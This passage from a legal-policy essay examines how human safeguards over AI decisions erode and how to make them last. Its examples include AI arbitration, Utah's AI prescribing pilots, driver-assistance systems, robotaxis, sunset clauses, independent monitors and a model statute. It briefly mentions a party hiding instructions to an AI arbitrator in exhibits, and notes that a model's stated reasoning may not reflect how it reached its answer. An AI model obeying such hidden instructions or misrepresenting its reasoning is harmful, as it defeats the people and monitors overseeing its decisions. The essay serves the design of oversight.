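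The gap is real but narrower than Evans suggests. Section 10 also covers an award "procured by" fraud, whoever committed it. An award that a party won by hiding instructions to the AI in its exhibits would fit those words well. A court could also find that an AI had exceeded its powers by deciding a claim nobody had submitted, and the court wouldn't need to ask whether the AI understood its limits. Evans is wrong that section 9 requires arbitrators to sign their awards. The Act's signature requirement is in section 7 and applies to witness summonses.

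In *Stranger Disputes*, Szalai (2024) takes the opposite view of the Act. He stresses that it never defines arbitration, and concludes from its text, history and policy that both an agreement to use an AI arbitrator and the resulting award should be binding. In the Bloomberg Government article, Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, describes the textual argument that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and that these parties agreed to a machine. But she questions whether a court would enforce an award that no human had approved.

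Horton and Evans probably have the better argument before the current Supreme Court, which gave "contracts of employment" its 1925 meaning in *New Prime*. But their evidence isn't conclusive, because every arbitrator in 1925 was a person, and dictionary writers and drafters would have used words like "person" and "he" without meaning to exclude anything else.

The answer will also affect who can set safeguards. If Horton is right, each state can permit, ban or set conditions on AI arbitration, but on Szalai's reading the Act could override state limits, as it overrode Montana's rule that arbitration notices be in underlined capitals. Szalai thinks AI arbitrators are unsuitable for consumer and workplace disputes, but if his reading is right, Congress might have to write that exception. California's Senate passed a bill on January 29, 2026, to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions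 to generative AI. Horton has warned, according to Bloomberg Government, that federal law might override a complete ban unless the Supreme Court decides that automated procedures fall outside the Act.

An award is easier to defend if a human signs it. Horton would let arbitrators use AI if they don't treat its output as conclusive. He compares this with a Wisconsin decision that lets judges consider a computer's risk score when sentencing, as long as the score doesn't determine the result. The AAA's procedure seems lawful under that test, but an arbitrator who signed every draft without reading it would fail.

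### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

In the first American case to raise that problem, a customer of the video game company Valve alleged that a human arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case and had combined several claims without consent. He had lost the AAA arbitration, which began before the AI arbitrator existed. In December 2025 a federal court in California dismissed his petition because it raised no question of federal law and involved less than $75,000. The judge did not decide whether the arbitrator had delegated the decision, or whether that would have mattered.

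Horton doubts that even an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an American award. The Quebec court that set aside an award in April 2026 could infer delegation from citations to nonexistent decisions. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there is no such obvious error. The AAA could partly answer that question for its own system by publishing how often its arbitrators change the result in the AI's draft.

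### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets companies test AI under regulatory mitigation agreements. The state agrees not to apply certain rules to one company, and the company accepts written conditions. Each agreement has a sunset clause, meaning it expires unless renewed. As passed, the Act limited agreements to 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more.

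The first prescribing pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers renewals of nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions and excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Politico reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI acted alone. A renewal is a fairly narrow delegation, because a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. The AI still has to detect changes, such as a new pregnancy or a second medicine that interacts with the first.

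A pilot that began on October 5, 2026, goes further. An AI from Nolla Health can issue a new prescription for acne without a doctor's visit, although it can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

| Patients | What the physician does |
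|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The first stage can prevent a mistake, while the later ones can only find it and limit the harm. Relying on the later stages may be reasonable for a skin cream, since most bad reactions are mild and stop when the patient stops using the cream, but it would be much harder to justify for a blood thinner.

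The stages depend on the number of patients treated, which does not measure safety. If the AI makes a serious mistake with 3 percent of patients, there is still about a 5 percent chance that the first 100 will include no such mistake. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the state could be about 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.6 percent. The first 100 patients can therefore reveal a badly flawed system, but they are too few to reveal much about rare dangers.

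A weekly sample is weaker still, because if the physician checks 20 decisions a week and one in 100 is wrong, she will see no mistakes in about four weeks out of five. She would do better to check mainly risky cases, such as patients who report a pregnancy or a rash that doesn't look like ordinary acne, along with a smaller random sample.

A serious injury that a physician would probably have prevented would justify stopping the schedule or returning to approval in advance. So would a rate of physician corrections above a limit set before the pilot began, or a change to the AI model, because the first 500 patients tested the old version. The state would also need to follow up with patients directly, because someone whose rash gets worse may go to another doctor, and Nolla would then count her as a success.

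As with any low overturn rate, a low rate of corrections by the physicians would not prove that the AI is accurate. The state could have a second physician prescribe for some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice, then compare the results.

### Drivers who have to watch the road

Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. The driver's duty resembles an airline pilot's, except that most drivers have no special training, no copilot and much less time to react.

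Many drivers don't supervise driver-assistance systems well. After investigating Autopilot for almost three years, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported in April 2024 that drivers' foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

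Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA soon opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

A manufacturer can also relax supervision with a software update. In December 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most states ban texting while driving, so the update relaxed the car's enforcement of the driver's legal duty but not the duty itself. Two months earlier, NHTSA had begun investigating nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

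NHTSA relaxed its crash reporting rule in 2025. Since 2021, it has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while automation is on or shortly after it switches off. In June 2025, it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only listed consequence was a towed vehicle. The agency wanted to reduce paperwork and concentrate on serious crashes, which is a fair aim. But a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could come from the new rule rather than from safer cars. The reports also omit miles driven, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from them.

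### Driverless cars

California lets companies remove the human driver in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. A separate commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Companies have to apply for each step, and the DMV can suspend a permit.

The DMV used that power against Cruise, owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General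 Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension shows that a regulator can quickly put a human driver back in the car, without a new law, if it controls the permit and learns what happened.

Texas started with far fewer conditions and later added some. Under a 2017 law, driverless cars needed no special state permit. When Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car, and in January 2026 it decided on its own to begin offering some rides without one. But in June 2025 Texas had passed a law that requires commercial driverless services to get state authorization and lets the state suspend it if the cars endanger the public. California tightened its rules too. Its police previously had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law, but from July 2026 they can issue a notice to the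 company.

The crash data give a good reason for removing the driver from at least one company's cars. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities, and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Some of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the company had to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data.

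The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal injury for every 80 million miles, so even average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in the study's 56.7 million. A fleet with a good average record can also keep making the same mistake. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. A software fault affects every car in the fleet, so the danger to children isn't limited to one route, as it would be with a single careless driver.

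### Who decides when the human can leave

The conditions in the table applied when each delegation began, except that the Level 2 duty still applies to every journey.

| Delegation | Human check | Who can relax it | What leads to relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA's AI arbitrator | An arbitrator reviews and signs every award | The AAA | Its own decision to change the rules |
| Nolla's acne prescriptions | A physician approves each one for 100 patients | Utah, in its agreement with the company | The number of patients treated |
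| Level 2 driver assistance | The driver watches the road | The manufacturer can weaken the monitoring, though not the driver's legal duty | Its own decision, unless NHTSA intervenes |
| Driverless cars in California | A safety driver during the first tests | The DMV | An application for the next permit |

Utah's timetable has a clear advantage over the AAA's rules because everyone knows in advance when supervision will decrease, so critics can object before it happens. The AAA's users have to watch for a new version of its rules. But a timetable also leads people to expect the next stage, and a company may hire too few physicians to continue full review if the early results are poor.

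California ties each step more closely to an official decision, though this is slower and depends on the regulator's judgment. Its method works for cars partly because their crashes, like those of airliners, are hard to hide. The only sign of a wrong arbitration award is a disappointed party, and a correct award leaves one too. The AAA would therefore have to look for errors, for instance by having a second arbitrator decide some cases from scratch.

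## Legal devices for making a safeguard last

The American Arbitration Association can end human review of its AI's awards by rewriting its own rules, whereas a company in California needs a permit before it removes the safety driver from a self-driving car. Legislators have several devices for preventing a delegate from making such decisions itself. Most are much older than AI, so there is some evidence of how they work and fail.

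### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause changes only a law's default rule, as Gersen points out in a study of temporary legislation. If legislators do nothing, a permanent power continues, while a power with a sunset clause ends. Ending the power by default solves the retrieval problem. The Section 122 tariff, for example, lapsed in July 2026 without a vote.

An approaching expiry date can also force a reform. Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it, when the law behind the program was about to expire. According to Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?*, the program might have survived intact without that deadline. *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) concludes that Congress should put expiry dates in security laws so that everyone involved has to reconsider them from time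 to time.

Legislatures usually renew security powers. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) cites an international study which found that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. For example, sixteen sections of the USA Patriot Act were due to end in 2005, but Congress reauthorized the Act several times after little evaluation.

Debates on renewing an expiring law can be short and poorly attended. When the House of Lords debated in 2003 whether to renew Britain's power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, only four members spoke, including the minister proposing renewal, according to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*. In 2006, 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements. A Commons committee spent 32 minutes considering whether to extend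 a later set of powers for five years. In the United States, a 1990 survey found that 12 states had stopped regular sunset reviews of their agencies because the reviews were expensive, lobbyists fought them and few agencies closed.

Other temporary laws may expire more often than security powers do. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, examined temporary laws of all kinds in Israel's parliament and found that most expired. But many temporary laws deal with a passing problem, and nobody fights to keep them. An AI system that has been deciding claims for five years will have a supplier, a budget and staff who depend on it, so its renewal will probably look more like that of a security power.

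Experiments suggest that temporary measures also get renewed because people support a policy more once it is in force. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Israelis about a policy that would let interrogators use physical measures on terrorism suspects. When the policy was new, 59.2 percent approved it. When it was already in force and about to expire, 74.8 percent wanted to extend it, although nobody had told them whether it worked. Support was similar whether the policy had lasted six months or five years.

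In another of their experiments, 395 people could reject the policy, approve it permanently or approve it temporarily. Only 17.5 percent chose permanent approval, but 43.8 percent chose temporary approval. So a sunset clause can win a majority for a power that people would otherwise refuse, and the power is then easier to keep. The participants were members of the public, not legislators, and some may have assumed that an existing policy had worked. Motsenok and colleagues suggest that renewal should require a larger majority or a completely new law. A legislature generally can't bind its successors to a larger majority, but it could require one for votes by a regulator's board.

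Even when a power expires, the effect may be small. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies obtain foreigners' communications from U.S. companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* that it was about to lapse for the first time in June 2026, after a failed House vote. It expired that Friday. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill, which was unrelated to the merits of the surveillance. Companies still had to hand over material, because the law lets collection continue until the court's yearly approval runs out, according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers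 Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats were pressing in November to renew the power before the new Congress arrived.

Some expiry dates have no practical effect. Congress often authorizes spending on a program for a few years, then keeps funding it after the authorization ends. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), a report by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), lists 1,447 expired authorizations, of which 512 were linked to $494 billion of spending in 2026. In its 2024 report, CBO estimated that 49 percent of the authorizations it identified had expired at least ten years earlier. The oldest ended in 1980.

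A sunset clause for an AI system should therefore end the system's power to decide, never the safeguard, because a delay in renewing an expired safeguard would favor the delegate. The clause should also specify what happens to cases already under way. It should set a calendar date for expiry, unlike Canada's 2001 anti-terrorism law, which set expiry for the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after the end of 2006. It should require a published evaluation before renewal, since many clauses require only a vote, as Molloy and colleagues found.

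### If a court strikes down the safeguard

After *Chadha*, the executive kept powers that Congress had granted subject to a veto. Legislators can prevent this with an inseverability clause, which ends the power if a court strikes down the safeguard. A fallback clause is a milder version that replaces the invalid arrangement with a stricter one.

Congress included a fallback clause in its deficit-control law of 1985. The law gave the Comptroller General, whom Congress could remove, the final say over automatic spending cuts. Under the fallback clause, the cuts would need a joint resolution of Congress if a court invalidated this arrangement. The Supreme Court invalidated it in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the fallback took effect. Congress had to pass a new law in 1987 to give the job to the President's budget office.

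Such a clause also changes who wants to sue. A company that dislikes having to employ human reviewers has little to gain from overturning that duty if doing so would also end its permission to use AI. But people who oppose the AI system altogether would have a new reason to challenge its safeguards in court. The clause does nothing if judges uphold the safeguard but read it narrowly, or if the responsible agency stops enforcing it.

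### Rights that people can't sign away in advance

The simplest protection against waiver is to let people give up a right only after they know what the dispute is about. England did this for shipping, commodity and insurance contracts in 1979, and Congress did it for sexual harassment claims in 2022.

A safeguard's wording has to be specific. The general ban on waiver in the Securities Act of 1933 eventually failed to keep investors' claims in court. A clause for AI decisions should therefore name each protection that an earlier agreement can't remove, including a hearing before a person, access to a court and the chance to share costs with others. If a U.S. state adopts such a clause for private contracts, the Federal Arbitration Act may override the part about courts. Congress could avoid that problem by enacting the exception itself.

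### A right to sue

Borrowers could still sue over misleading credit notices after the CFPB withdrew its guidance. A right to sue preserves a safeguard when a regulator loses interest, but only if the claim is worth bringing and the claimant can get the evidence.

American federal courts add another obstacle by requiring people to show a concrete harm before they can recover damages. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages for the bureau's careless matching. The bureau had broken the same rule for the other 6,332, but the Court found that they had not suffered a concrete harm.

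Someone whose application an AI system refused can usually point to such a harm. Someone whose application succeeded without the human check that the law required will find this harder, and has no reason to sue. A legislature could help people who do have a claim by awarding them a fixed sum and legal costs. It could also require the delegate to keep records of each decision, and tell courts to assume the claimant is right if those records are missing. That last rule would have greatly helped the subpostmasters.

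### A monitor with guaranteed access

Most people can't tell whether a reviewer spent ten minutes or four seconds on their case, but an outside monitor can find out and tell them if the law lets it see the records and publish its findings.

Access alone may change little. In 2016, Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor was reviewing the security service's powers to question and detain people, which were due to expire in 2018 under a sunset clause. Based on past experience, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, expected neither the clause nor the review to affect those powers meaningfully.

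A monitor's findings matter more if the law attaches a consequence to them. For an AI system, the strongest consequence would be to bar the delegate from reducing human review without the monitor's certificate. This would also put pressure on the monitor, so the delegate should have no part in choosing it, and the monitor's income should grow with the number of decisions it has to check.

### Relaxing a safeguard only on evidence

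Utah's acne pilot relaxes supervision after a set number of patients. The state could have set a maximum error rate instead, but then it would have had to decide how many cases to check and how many mistakes to allow.

Suppose an agency may stop reviewing refusals once it is 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong. To test this, independent officials decide a random sample of the refused cases afresh. Passing any test in the table would give the agency that confidence, and the last column shows the chance that a system would pass if its true error rate were only 1 in 200.

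| Refusals checked | Errors allowed | Chance that the better system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% |
| 1,500 | 8 | 66% |

A system that was wrong 1 time in 100 would nearly always stay under full review, whichever of the three tests was used. But under the small test, a system with half that error rate would also stay under full review more than three-quarters of the time. An agency that wants less human review therefore has a reason to pay for a larger sample, which is the right incentive.

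Any relaxation of a safeguard should end automatically if the evidence for it goes out of date, which will most often happen because there is a new version of the AI. In a 2026 article on administrative law, Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger" for government systems, which would require an agency to go through the procedure for changing a rule if an update in effect amends the rule that the system applies. The same idea works for human review, where a certificate for one version should not cover a materially different one.

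### What scholars take from administrative law

Caputo has written two papers on how the law of agencies might apply to AI. In the 2025 paper, he proposes that AI systems that help govern AI should have limited tasks and clear instructions, just as Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. For example, an AI could do the research and propose the level of risk at which a developer must run its most thorough safety tests, but an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. An AI could also decide how to divide a company's testing budget, if it explained its choices and a person approved any very large shift. Caputo would also require these systems to consider public comments.

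His proposal depends heavily on human approval and written reasons. The experiments with biased hiring and lending tools give reason for caution about human approval. He hopes researchers will be able to check a model's reasoning more completely than a court can check an official's. That would be an advantage over human agencies, but a model's written reasoning is not always what produced its answer.

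In the 2026 paper, Caputo argues that judges have come to check an agency's procedure because examining its technical work takes so much effort, and that AI could make substantive review practical. A judge's staff could use AI to find the assumptions behind a 200-page explanation, or to look for evidence in the record that contradicts the agency's conclusion.

He would also require a dossier for each AI system that an agency uses, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would give weight to decisions from systems that the agency had audited to a set standard. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, several hundred of them "high-impact".

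This is a promising answer to the problem of ten officials with 200,000 files, but it has two weaknesses. An audit can show that a system is right 99 times in 100, but the person in the hundredth case still needs someone to look at it. And if the court's AI and the agency's AI come from the same developer, they may make the same mistakes.

### A model clause

The clause below combines these devices for a government department that wants to use AI to decide benefit claims.

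1. The Department may use an automated system to decide claims until December 31, 2030, and has no other power to do so. A decision counts as the system's if an official relies heavily on its answer.
2. The Department may refuse a claim only if an official who has not seen the system's answer also decides to refuse it.
3. Part 2 does not apply while the Monitor certifies, from a random sample decided afresh, 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 refusal in 100 is wrong. A certificate ends after one year, or earlier if the Department materially changes the system or the Monitor withdraws it.
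4. The Monitor may inspect every record, submit test claims and publish its findings without approval. The Department pays it a fixed sum for each claim decided.
5. A claimant may have any refusal decided afresh by an official, and may sue to enforce this section and recover her costs. No agreement made before the refusal limits these rights.
6. If a court holds any of parts 2 to 5 invalid, the power in part 1 ends 90 days later.

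If the Department refuses 100,000 claims a year and an official needs 20 minutes for each, part 2 takes about 33,000 hours a year, the work of 21 people. Checking a sample of 1,500 takes 500 hours. The Department therefore has a strong reason to seek a certificate, which it can get only by showing that the system works.

The next table tests the clause against the six routes by which safeguards weaken.

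| Route | What resists it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Removing a part takes a public vote, and the whole power ends in 2030 if nobody acts | A majority could repeal parts 2 to 6 and keep part 1 |
| Reinterpretation | A number and a blind decision leave less room than "meaningful involvement" | Judges may read "wrong" or "materially" narrowly |
| Severance | Part 6 ends the power | A court might sever part 6 as well |
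| Waiver | Part 5 covers every agreement made before the refusal | A claimant who needs money may accept a poor settlement afterwards |
| Nominal review | Officials decide before they see the system's answer | Officials in a hurry may refuse everything |
| Substitution | Part 1 rules out other powers and disguised automation | The Department may deny that officials rely "heavily" on the system |

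If hurried officials refuse every claim put in front of them, the system alone decides who gets a benefit, even though the Department has fully complied with part 2. The Monitor therefore needs to submit test claims that ought to succeed. Part 4 also guards against drift, because the Monitor's income rises with the number of claims.

The clause protects least against repeal, and no drafting can change that, because a determined majority can repeal any ordinary statute. It can only ensure that legislators have to repeal it openly, with the Monitor's error figures already published.

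### Promises by AI companies

Many current safeguards on the most capable AI systems are promises by the companies that build them. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to a unilateral pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

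That argument has some force, and it resembles the worry in the 1970s that London would lose arbitrations to other countries. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it decided for itself to end the promise that restrained it. Nobody outside the company had a right to object. A law that binds every developer would largely remove the competitive reason for dropping the promise, at least within one country.

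Outside assessors are a newer safeguard. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

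These arrangements give outsiders much better access than most monitors of AI have had. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison describes their daily work well, but a bank can't remove its examiners, because their access comes from a statute. The AI companies' assessors rely on agreements with the companies they assess. A legislature could require companies to give the same access, using the existing agreements as a guide to which terms are workable.

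### The case against lasting safeguards

Some scholars think legislators should do less. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes the usual response to a new technology as "wonder, then fear, then legislation". Dickinson argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, that the largest companies will shape the rules, and that agencies will then find the rules too hard to update. He would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for harm and the enforcement of contracts, which judges can adapt case by case.

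The model clause shows that his worry about large companies is justified. If it applied to lenders, a lender with 100,000 refusals a year would spend 18 seconds per refusal on reviewing the sample of 1,500, averaged over all its refusals. A lender with 2,000 refusals would average 15 minutes, almost as much as if it reviewed them all. The rule would therefore favor large lenders unless small ones could share one audit, which they could do if they used the same system on similar applicants.

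General law is a less convincing substitute because it works best when a person knows she has been harmed and can prove who caused it. The subpostmasters had the ordinary rules of evidence and contract, but many waited two decades for a remedy because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the proof.

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 is the standard warning about rules that outlive their purpose. It required at least three people to attend a steam vehicle on the road, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, and it limited speed to four miles an hour, or two in towns. These precautions were reasonable when the vehicles were heavy engines that frightened horses. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag and cut the distance to 20 yards, but someone still had to walk ahead. That was too strict for the light motor cars of the 1890s, but the rule covered them until Parliament exempted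 them in 1896.

Lift attendants are a more mixed example. Passengers could operate push-button lifts themselves by the early twentieth century, but many large buildings kept attendants until the 1950s, partly because people distrusted a lift with nobody in charge. When the attendants left, better safeguards remained, including doors that had to close before the lift moved, alarm buttons and regular inspections.

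In *Cyborg Justice and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (2019), Rebecca Crootof warns that turning legal rules into software makes them more permanent, so courts that decide cases with AI may stop developing the law. Part 3 of the model clause could make this worse, because a department that loses its certificate whenever it changes its system may keep an outdated system for years. The department should therefore be able to test a new version on past claims while still using the old one, and switch once the Monitor has certified the new version.

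Lawmakers can answer these objections by making a safeguard hard to remove quietly but possible to change on evidence. The 1865 Act required a man to walk ahead of the vehicle and set no safety standard that a better method could have met. A rule that sets a maximum error rate lets the method change, so the Department can adopt a better check than human review if one appears, and prove that it works.

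That approach suits safeguards whose only purpose is accuracy. A hearing also lets a person explain herself, and a named official gives the public someone to hold responsible. A very low error rate does not show that people no longer need these things, so part 5 keeps the right to a fresh decision by an official even while a certificate is in force.
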